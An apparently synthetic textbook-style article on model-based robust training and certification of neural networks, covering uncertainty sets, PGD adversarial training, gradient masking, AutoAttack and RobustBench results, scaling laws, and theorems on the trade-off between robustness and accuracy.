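# Model-based certification and robust training of neural networks

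## Uncertainty sets and the claims made about a network

Robust training aims to make a neural network give the right answer when its input changes, and certification aims to prove that it does. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label or a steering command. Small changes in the photograph can make the output wrong, so engineers specify which changes they care about, train the network to handle them, and then check the result. The methods are model-based when this specification is an explicit mathematical model, for example of sensor noise, snowfall, or how an aircraft moves. Any guarantee about the network holds only under the assumptions of that model.

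Ordinary training uses no such description. The designer collects pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label, and chooses a loss, a number that is near zero when the network with weights w clearly favours the correct label and grows as the answer gets worse. An algorithm then changes w in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss on the examples. The designer wants a low expected loss over the distribution behind the examples, written E[loss(x, y; w)], and uses the average to estimate it. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, observe that this procedure makes no allowance for variation in the training data. A network can do well on fresh test data from the same source and still fail badly on other data.

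One such failure is the adversarial example, an input deliberately and slightly altered to make the network err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest alteration that produced a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the alterations were hard to see. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, alterations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly.

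Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels and every pixel changes by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, even though ε stays the same. Random noise mostly cancels out in the same sum. In their test on a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, the worst-case change at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The explanation is less settled for deep networks, and Anderson and colleagues list memorisation and reliance on surface statistics among the rival accounts.

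The other failure can occur without an adversary, when the inputs in use come from a different distribution than the training examples did. This is called distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets that exhibit it, including tissue slides from a hospital outside the training set and animal photographs from new camera traps. In its satellite-image task, a network that labels land use was right 55.3% of the time on images of the Americas and 32.8% on images of Africa. Faults in the pipeline that computes a model's inputs can also cause a shift. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate these faults from changes in the population. They add that detecting a shift does not reveal its effect on accuracy, because correct labels often arrive late or never.

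The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies distribution shifts by whether the change is in the inputs (covariate shift), the label proportions (label shift), or the relation between input and label (concept shift). Concept shift is a problem for robust training, which changes the input x but keeps the label y, and so assumes that the relation between them does not change.

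### The robust objective

Both failures suggest the same repair, which is to put the changes into the training problem. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, write the change as a function G(x, δ), a model of variation, which takes an input x and a setting δ and returns the changed input. The settings range over an uncertainty set Δ. Training then means solving

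min over w of E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(G(x, δ), y; w) ].

For one example and fixed weights, the inner maximum is the loss under the setting in Δ that hurts the network most. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over the data, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights to make that average as small as possible. If Δ contains only a setting that leaves x unchanged, the problem reduces to ordinary training. Because y stays fixed, Δ should contain only changes that preserve the right answer. For handwritten digits, Δ should not include the full circle of rotations, since rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9.

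The idea is older than its use on neural networks. From the late 1970s, engineers in what became robust control designed feedback controllers that had to work for every machine whose parameters lay within stated limits, since nobody knows a real machine's parameters exactly. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, credit that community with much of the motivation for their field. Robust optimisation looks for the best decision that satisfies its constraints for every value of the unknowns in a set. It needs no probability distribution over the unknowns, unlike stochastic optimisation, the main alternative.

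The set-based approach can be easier to compute than the stochastic approach and less sensitive to small changes in the data. In a portfolio problem with ten assets, Bertsimas and colleagues solved 600 robust versions in under ten minutes, while eight stochastic versions took 5.2 hours. When they randomly perturbed the return data by up to 2%, at least one of the robust approaches beat the stochastic portfolio at every return level. This result comes from a single random trial, though they call its outcome typical.

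*Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) applies the idea to neural networks by defining an uncertainty set around each training example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) bases its training method on the min-max form, which it traces back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The paper stresses that this form is attractive because, if the worst-case loss is small for an example, no change in the set can fool the network there.

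The worst change is easy to compute in the portfolio problem, but not for a neural network. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove that finding it exactly is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, units that compute max(0, z), so nobody expects an efficient method that always works. In practice, one either searches for a bad δ with an attack, which may understate the maximum, or computes an upper bound, which may overstate it.

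### Four models in one notation

Most of the content of a robustness result sits in the choice of G and Δ. These four choices cover most of the field.

| Model | G(x, δ) | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | x + δ | every δ whose norm is at most ε |
| Known rotation | R(δ)x, the image turned through the angle δ | a range of angles, such as −30° to 30° |
| Learned weather | the image that a generative network makes from x and a code δ | a bounded set of codes |
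| Plant with disturbances | the states that follow from starting state x under disturbances δ = (δ₁, δ₂, …) | every sequence whose terms each stay within a stated bound |

Added noise is the oldest kind of uncertainty set in the study of adversarial examples. A norm measures the size of the noise, and the radius ε limits it. In the max norm, ε limits the change in each pixel; in the Euclidean norm, it limits the square root of the summed squared changes. A value of ε therefore means little unless the norm is known. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this threat model is "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They defend it as a minimum test because a network that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones, although passing proves nothing about realistic changes.

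Robey and colleagues extend this objection. Snow on a traffic sign changes many pixels by a lot, so a small ball around the sunny image doesn't contain the snowy one, and a ball large enough to contain it would also contain images that show nothing recognizable. Rotation has the same problem, but there G comes from geometry, with the angle as its only parameter. Weather has no such formula, so they train a generative network on unlabelled images to act as G. Any resulting claim applies only to the images G can generate, which may differ from real snowy images if G renders snow badly.

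In the last row, the plant is the physical system being controlled, such as an aircraft, and the disturbances might be gusts of wind. The network is part of G because its steering commands help determine the next state, which then becomes its next input. The loss penalises a trajectory that enters an unsafe region. An error that is harmless in one step can build up over a hundred steps.

When an adversary makes the changes, the uncertainty set is part of a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues define as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any error or a particular one, such as passing off malware as harmless. The adversary's knowledge may range from nothing to full access to the weights, and they advise assuming that the adversary knows how the defence works. The uncertainty set describes the capabilities, and it need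 not be small, since altered malware may look quite different and still do its damage. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because some enormous change will always succeed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models for much the same reason.

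### Sets of distributions

Each set in the table belongs to a single input. One can instead let the whole data distribution vary, and minimise over w the largest expected loss under any distribution P in some class. Sinha and colleagues use a ball containing every P within Wasserstein distance ρ of the data distribution. The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of moving one distribution onto the other.

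Because ρ limits the average move, the adversary can move some inputs farther than others. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs and moves are measured by their length. A set of radius 0.1 around each input lets every input move by 0.1. A ball of distributions with ρ = 0.1 allows that too, but it also lets one input move by 10 if the other 99 stay put. The guarantee therefore bounds the average loss over a population and doesn't show whether a particular image is safe. However, as Anderson and colleagues explain, if the ball around the training sample contains the true distribution, the worst case over the ball also bounds the expected loss on new data.

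An uncertainty set can also be a set of mixtures instead of a ball. Koh and colleagues describe their data as a mixture of domains, such as regions or hospitals, and let the proportions change. The expected loss is linear in those proportions, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst domain. For land use, that domain was Africa, where accuracy was 32.8%.

### From a failed attack to a proof

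Robustness results are usually reported as a percentage and a radius, whatever kind of evidence supports them. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and it does not measure how the network behaves under the changes in Δ. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack has searched Δ for a harmful change. Such a search is far more likely to find a failure than random testing is. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases. But a better attack may later find failures that the first one missed, and they report that most published defences soon proved weaker than claimed.

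A statistical certificate makes the stronger claim that the answer holds over all of Δ, with a stated probability, perhaps one in a thousand, that the procedure has certified wrongly. A proof with no such exception is stronger still. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the usual statement for a norm ball, which is that the correct label's score exceeds every other label's score at every point of the ball around x. A proof for a whole region of inputs, such as every state from which an aircraft might begin its approach, is more ambitious. It is feasible when someone can write the region down, which nobody can do for the set of all photographs of dogs. Guarantees over balls of distributions do not fit neatly on this scale, because they can cover future inputs without guaranteeing the answer for any particular one.

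For a fixed test set and a fixed Δ, three of these quantities fall in a definite order. Let true robust accuracy be the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change in Δ. Then

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) explains why verified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy measured under attack. A verifier computes an upper bound on how far any wrong label's score can rise above the correct one's. If the bound is negative, the true worst case is negative too, and the input is robust. If the bound is positive, the input may be fragile or the bound may be loose, so some robust inputs go uncounted. A successful attack proves an input fragile, but a failed one doesn't prove it robust, so some fragile inputs are counted as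 robust. This order depends on the verifier being sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved, and on the attack staying inside Δ.

Certified accuracy can be well below a network's true robust accuracy. On one digit classifier, Maleki and colleagues found that a slow verifier alone certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes. Running a faster verifier first, and the slow one only on the remaining inputs, certified 36% in 72 minutes, partly because the slow method often failed to converge. The network was the same in both runs, and their upper bound put its true robust accuracy between 36% and 48%. Differences in certified accuracy between two papers may therefore partly reflect the verifiers they used.

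All three figures describe only the inputs in the test set. A verifier that succeeds on 600 of 1,000 test images has proved a separate statement about each of those 600 images and nothing about images outside the test set. For future images, the 60% is a statistical estimate, accurate to about three percentage points either way if they come from the same distribution. One can also run the verifier on each new image, but without the correct label, a proof shows only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

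*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures how an estimate of a classifier's precision can stop holding when the data changes. It studies classifiers that decline to answer when unsure and have a formal guarantee on the precision of the answers they do give. On requests to a conversational assistant, the old policy's precision fell to 0.753 when 30% of the requests fitted no known category. Reweighting the data to the exact new proportions restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting could not correct for a change in the relation between input and label when the inputs stayed the same.

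### A score with two coordinates

A small example shows how much depends on the model. Suppose an input has two coordinates, a and b, and a classifier answers "yes" when the score 2a − b is positive. At (1, 0.5), the score is 1.5.

Suppose that each coordinate may change by up to ε, independently of the other. The worst change lowers a and raises b, which reduces the score by 2ε + ε = 3ε, or ε times the sum of absolute weights in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. This calculation is already a certificate, because it proves that the score stays positive for every ε below 0.5. Random testing would make the network look more robust than it is. At ε = 0.6, the worst corner of the square takes the score to −0.3, but only about one in 64 points drawn uniformly from the square makes it negative.

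Now let G be a brightness model that adds the same δ to both coordinates. The score becomes 2(1 + δ) − (0.5 + δ) = 1.5 + δ, which is positive whenever |δ| is below 1.5. The certified radius has tripled for the same classifier. A cruder verifier that bounds each coordinate separately, ignoring that they move together, would again calculate that the score could fall by 3|δ|. It could not certify the input at a radius of 1, even though the classification is robust there. Such an input counts towards true robust accuracy but not towards certified accuracy.

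The larger radius applies only to changes in brightness. Shifting the input by 0.5 along the direction (−1, 1), from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1), makes the score exactly zero. No change in brightness produces this shift, so the brightness certificate doesn't cover it. The certificate for independent changes covers every smaller shift in that direction, but not this one.

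## Experiments with adversarial training

Adversarial training pursues the min-max objective directly. For each training example, an attack searches the uncertainty set for a change that raises the loss, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed example. The modern version starts with a 2018 conference paper by Mądry and colleagues. Most experiments since then use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The usual uncertainty set is a max-norm ball with ε = 8/255, so each colour value may shift by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

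### One training step

The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. It begins at a random δ inside the uncertainty set and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign of the gradient shows, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the harmful direction, then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value:

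δ ← Π[ δ + α · sign(∇ loss(x + δ, y; w)) ],

where Π stands for the pulling back, called projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8. The same loop works for a model of variation G(x, δ) if gradients can pass through G, as in gradient search over weather settings.

For the earlier classifier with the score 2a − b, at the input (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.6 and α = 0.2, PGD starts from no change, lowers a and raises b three times, and reaches (0.4, 1.1), where the score is −0.3. This is the true worst case, and PGD stays there because projection cancels every further step. In a deep network the gradient varies from point to point, and PGD may stop at a local maximum of the loss that is far from the worst point in the set. Training then minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss, which is why some later methods mix in a proved upper bound.

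For the outer minimisation, the algorithm holds δ fixed, treats x + δ as an ordinary example with label y, and moves the weights one step down the gradient. Changing the weights can change the worst δ, so this step might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does when the loss is smooth and δ is a true maximum, because small shifts in δ near a maximum hardly affect the loss and only the change in the weights matters. Neither condition holds here, since the loss of a ReLU network has kinks and PGD finds δ only approximately. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

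Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to the attack. Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass for the gradient, as does the weight update. With seven steps, an epoch (one run through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images) takes 400,000 pairs of passes instead of 50,000. Ten steps are now common. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times the computation of an ordinary one. Counting passes gives eleven times, but the attack steps need no gradients for the weights, which probably explains the difference.

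Training on attacks that take a single large step fails at ε = 8, though it would need much less computation. Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained on one-step attacks learns to recognise the narrow family of images these attacks produce and has no resistance to PGD. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) reports that, by the end of training, a network trained this way correctly classified 75.43% of clean images, 94.22% of images altered by the one-step attack and 0.00% of images altered by a stronger attack.

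Network size also matters, because separating the balls around images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. Small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every input. The large network of Mądry and colleagues reached an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, its clean accuracy was 95.2%.

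### Why a failed attack proves little

The 45.8% is only an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image, the maxima it found lay far apart but had almost the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher maxima might exist. The conjecture has held up well for their own network, a version of which now scores 44.04% on the strongest standard test.

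Other defences fared worse, often because they relied on gradient masking, in which harmful changes to the input exist but the gradient does not point towards them, so gradient attacks can miss them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at one leading conference that year, all presented as robust to an adversary with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking.

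Some of the seven defences passed the image through a filter that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues kept the filter on the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. They often used the identity function, which closely approximates a filter that returns almost the same image. When a defence randomised the input, a single gradient was mostly noise, so they averaged gradients over many random draws to recover the signal. When a long chain of computations made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the search in variables that avoided the chain.

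These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. Without any added adversarial training, the six kept accuracies between 0% and 9%. The PGD-trained network kept 47%, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in it. They point out that an attacker needs only one successful attack to refute a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

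They also listed five signs that masking is likely: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones; attacks without access to the network beat attacks with it; random sampling finds errors that gradient search misses; a larger radius doesn't help the attacker; or unlimited changes still leave some images correctly classified. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the five signs do not cover every case of masking, so passing the checklist does not prove a defence sound. An automated detector in *Auto-ART* (2026) flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask their gradients. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be from 64% to 100%.

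### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Until 2020, the designers of a defence usually chose and tuned the attacks that tested it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated results to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant can make the attack work again without changing any of the network's decisions. On one network with this problem, accuracy was 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under a mixed set of attacks.

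AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls; one maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's output scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail.

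Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers and measured lower accuracy than published for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. Results for a network with an unusual activation function show why it helps to combine different attacks. Its designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. FAB found no errors beyond those on clean images, while the better of the two PGD variants reduced accuracy to 32.34% and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, and a later attack with more random restarts reduced it to 7.40%.

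The 7.40% comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack. According to its founding paper, *RobustBench*, the organisers also welcome adaptive attacks, which are tailored to one defence, so that designers do not simply adapt their defences to AutoAttack. The top-ranked network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and an accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack. An ordinarily trained network on the same list has 94.78% and 0.0% respectively.

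The second-place entry shows that masking remains a problem. Its designers added an operation called MeanSparse to the first-place network, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack that approximates the added operation on the backward pass, a technique Athalye and colleagues used in 2018, cut accuracy to 73.10%, lower than that of the network without MeanSparse.

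### Scaling laws and the limit near 90%

Six years of work therefore raised the figure from 44% to about 74%. To see whether more computation could close the remaining gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training sets held between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images at seven levels of quality. The training loss was TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. They then fitted the formula

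loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, while E remains even when both are unlimited. Because they let B and E depend on image quality, they could also estimate the result of training on perfect synthetic images.

The fit showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network less than a third of the size, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about a point. Training with more computation then produced the network that currently ranks first on the leaderboard.

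In the long-range forecast, however, accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. This extrapolates far beyond their experiments, which used a little over 10²² operations in total. The forecast also assumes current training methods, and they conclude that progress depends more on better algorithms and architectures than on scale.

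A limit below 100% might be an artefact of the formula, so the researchers compared it with human performance. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled these images with and without the attack. They averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked versions, some 25 points lower than on the clean ones. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the forecast limit. That assumption favours the human raters, and three raters from one team are a small sample.

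Many of the errors were reasonable because the attacked image no longer fitted its label, as when a horse no longer looked like a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, using the answers of the three people and of GPT-4, a language model that can read images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

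This is a problem with the uncertainty set itself. By this count, the assumption that perturbations leave the label unchanged fails for about 7% of the test images at ε = 8/255. A network with perfect robust accuracy would have to give answers that people would reject on some perturbed versions of those images.

### Work since 2024

The leaderboard has changed little since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest entry dates from 2024, and uses the leaderboard's 186 networks to measure how much robustness reduces clean accuracy. The 98 networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 have an average clean accuracy of 87.49%, 12 points below the best ordinary classifier. The average gap to ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture is 7.6 points. More than half of these comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody has published a figure for the exact one, but the exact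 matches alone give nearly the same gap, 7.9 points.

On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between the ten most robust networks and the best ordinary classifier is 5.9 points. The gap widens to 21 points on CIFAR-100, a harder task with a hundred classes. Bunzel names the MeanSparse network as the most robust, but relies on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, which the adaptive attack has since reduced.

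*PRBench* (2025) compares PGD training with other methods on probabilistic robustness, which concerns how often a random change from the set causes an error. This is a weaker requirement than avoiding errors under the worst change.

### An attacker with the wrong loss

Robey and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that the usual form of adversarial training has a flaw that better tuning cannot remove. Classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, has no useful gradient, so both the attacker and the defender optimize cross-entropy instead. This is safe for the defender because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits the error. But the attacker is trying to raise the error, and raising an upper bound does not necessarily do that.

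Their example is easy to check with ten classes. Suppose one change to the image makes the network give the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The answer is still right, and the cross-entropy is −log 0.11, or about 2.2. Another change gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The answer is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first change and misses the error.

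The example proves only that the failure can happen. Croce and Hein's measurements suggest that it varies widely between networks. The network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 44.75% under their cross-entropy attack and 44.28% under their attack with the alternative loss. For another defence, the accuracies were 57.07% and 43.50%.

The proposed remedy gives the two sides different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximises the margin

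score of class j − score of the correct class

over all allowed δ, and then keeps the δ with the largest result. If that margin is positive, the network has made an error. If even the largest possible margin is negative, no change in the set can cause one. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, now at the δ that the attacker has found. Robey and colleagues call the attack BETA, for "best targeted attack".

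The guarantee requires the true maximum of each margin, but gradient steps on a deep network may again stop at a local maximum. BETA therefore corrects the attack's objective but does not make the search exact. The method also requires a lot of computation, since each CIFAR-10 image needs nine searches, one for each wrong class.

When used to test nine leaderboard networks, BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack with 30 steps and no restarts, a good result for such a simple method. However, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that avoids cross-entropy did as well or slightly better on all nine with the same 30 steps. Evaluators had already adopted much of the remedy, and the newer contribution is its use in training.

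### Robust overfitting and unfamiliar attacks

Training with BETA has its clearest effect on robust overfitting. In PGD training, accuracy under attack on test images typically peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. It then falls as training continues, while clean accuracy hardly changes. Practitioners usually respond with early stopping, keeping the checkpoint that does best on held-out images.

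Robey and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with several methods and ran five attacks on both the best and the last checkpoint. The table shows the lowest of the five results.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
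| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

PGD training lost about four points between the two checkpoints, and BETA training lost almost nothing. Robey and colleagues infer that the surrogate loss causes robust overfitting. The result fits that explanation, but it comes from one small architecture and one dataset. With early stopping, ten-step BETA leads PGD by only 0.7 points under attack and 1.7 points in clean accuracy, and it must repeat each step for nine classes.

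Early stopping does not address attacks outside the set of perturbations used in training. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. A max-norm ball with ε = 8/255 allows every number to change by up to 0.031, which gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.5, also a common choice, excludes most such perturbations but allows a single number to change by 0.5, about 16 times the max-norm limit. Neither set contains the other, so training on one does not guarantee robustness to the other. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on max-norm attacks gives limited robustness under other norms.

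Adversarial training at one radius also may not protect a network at a larger radius in the same norm. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that value. The network seemed to resist Euclidean changes well, but their test used PGD, which may have overstated its robustness. In the max norm, Croce and Hein's random search found more errors on this network than any of their gradient attacks did.

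*Auto-ART* reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points across ten networks, which suggests that the problem persists in recent defences. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because the paper lists 64.58% accuracy under attack for one leaderboard network, while RobustBench lists 60.73%.

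## Theorems on robustness and accuracy

On CIFAR-10, robust networks are on average 7.6 points less accurate on unchanged images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Experiments alone cannot show whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, since a better network or training method might remove it. Theorems can answer this question for distributions that meet their assumptions. For some distributions every accurate classifier is fragile, but for others a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Which case holds depends largely on how far apart the classes are compared with the radius ε.

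In these theorems, clean accuracy and robust accuracy are probabilities over fresh inputs rather than fractions of a test set. Robust accuracy means the true value, not accuracy under a particular attack.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a distribution for which robustness necessarily reduces accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and equals −y otherwise. Each of d further features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

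A classifier that uses only x₁ is right with probability p. To do better, a classifier must predict a different label from x₁ in some of the cases where x₁ is wrong, and only the weak features help identify those cases. A single weak feature is almost useless, since with η = 0.03 its sign matches the label 51.2% of the time. The average of d = 10,000 weak features also has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is 1/√d = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

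An adversary can easily reverse the average by shifting every weak feature by 2η = 0.06 against the label. This changes the mean from ηy to −ηy, so the average is wrong 99.87% of the time. A shift of this size cannot reverse the sign of x₁, which would take a change of at least 1.

The conflict affects every classifier, including those that combine the features in some cleverer way. Let e be a classifier's error rate on unchanged inputs whose x₁ is right, and e′ its error rate on those whose x₁ is wrong. Its clean error is

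pe + (1 − p)e′.

After the attack, an input with label +1 and a correct x₁ has the same distribution as an unchanged input with label −1 and a wrong x₁. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so it gets the attacked input right only as often as it gets the unchanged one wrong. Averaged over both labels, its accuracy under this attack is

pe′ + (1 − p)e.

If the clean error is at most δ, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ when p = 0.95. At that value of p, 5% of inputs have a wrong x₁. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of them, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. At 95% the limit is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

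The theorem assumes a max-norm radius of at least 2η and p below 1. It assumes nothing about the training data, so unlimited examples would not help. Under slightly stronger conditions on η and p, Tsipras and colleagues also prove that ordinary training of a standard kind of linear classifier gives clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives p for both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, still presents the trade-off in this form.

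The attack in this example, however, gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class, so someone who knew the distribution but not the attack would usually choose the other label too. This casts doubt on the assumption that changes in the uncertainty set preserve the correct label.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error of any classifier into two parts:

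robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the probability of a wrong answer on an unchanged input. The boundary error is the probability that the answer is right but the decision boundary lies within ε of the input, so that some allowed change can make it wrong. The equation holds by definition and does not by itself imply that accuracy and robustness conflict, since both errors could be small.

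In one example, accuracy and robustness conflict. The line from 0 to 1 is divided into intervals of length ε, and the label alternates from one interval to the next. A classifier that follows the labels has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of an interval with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each. The conflict is unavoidable, but also rather artificial, because a step of length ε can change the true label.

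The split leads to the training loss called TRADES:

loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of loss(f(x), f(x′)).

The left-hand term encourages accuracy on unchanged inputs. The right-hand term encourages stability by comparing the network's output at x′ with its output at x instead of the label. PGD training uses the label in its attack and leaves out the unchanged input. Since the stability term is at its minimum when x′ = x, the gradient there is zero, and the attack must start from a tiny random displacement. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that a loss of this kind gives an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error, and that the bound is tight in the worst case. The multiclass version is a practical extension.

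Raising 1/λ gives stability more weight. The table shows the effect on a medium-sized network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and on a small one for handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, both under PGD attacks.

| 1/λ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under attack | Digits, clean | Digits, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
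| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the parameter from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0. On digits, the whole sweep lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point, so the trade-off depends heavily on the task. These figures come from one network and one loss for each dataset, and another method might do better on both measures.

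### Classes that lie far apart

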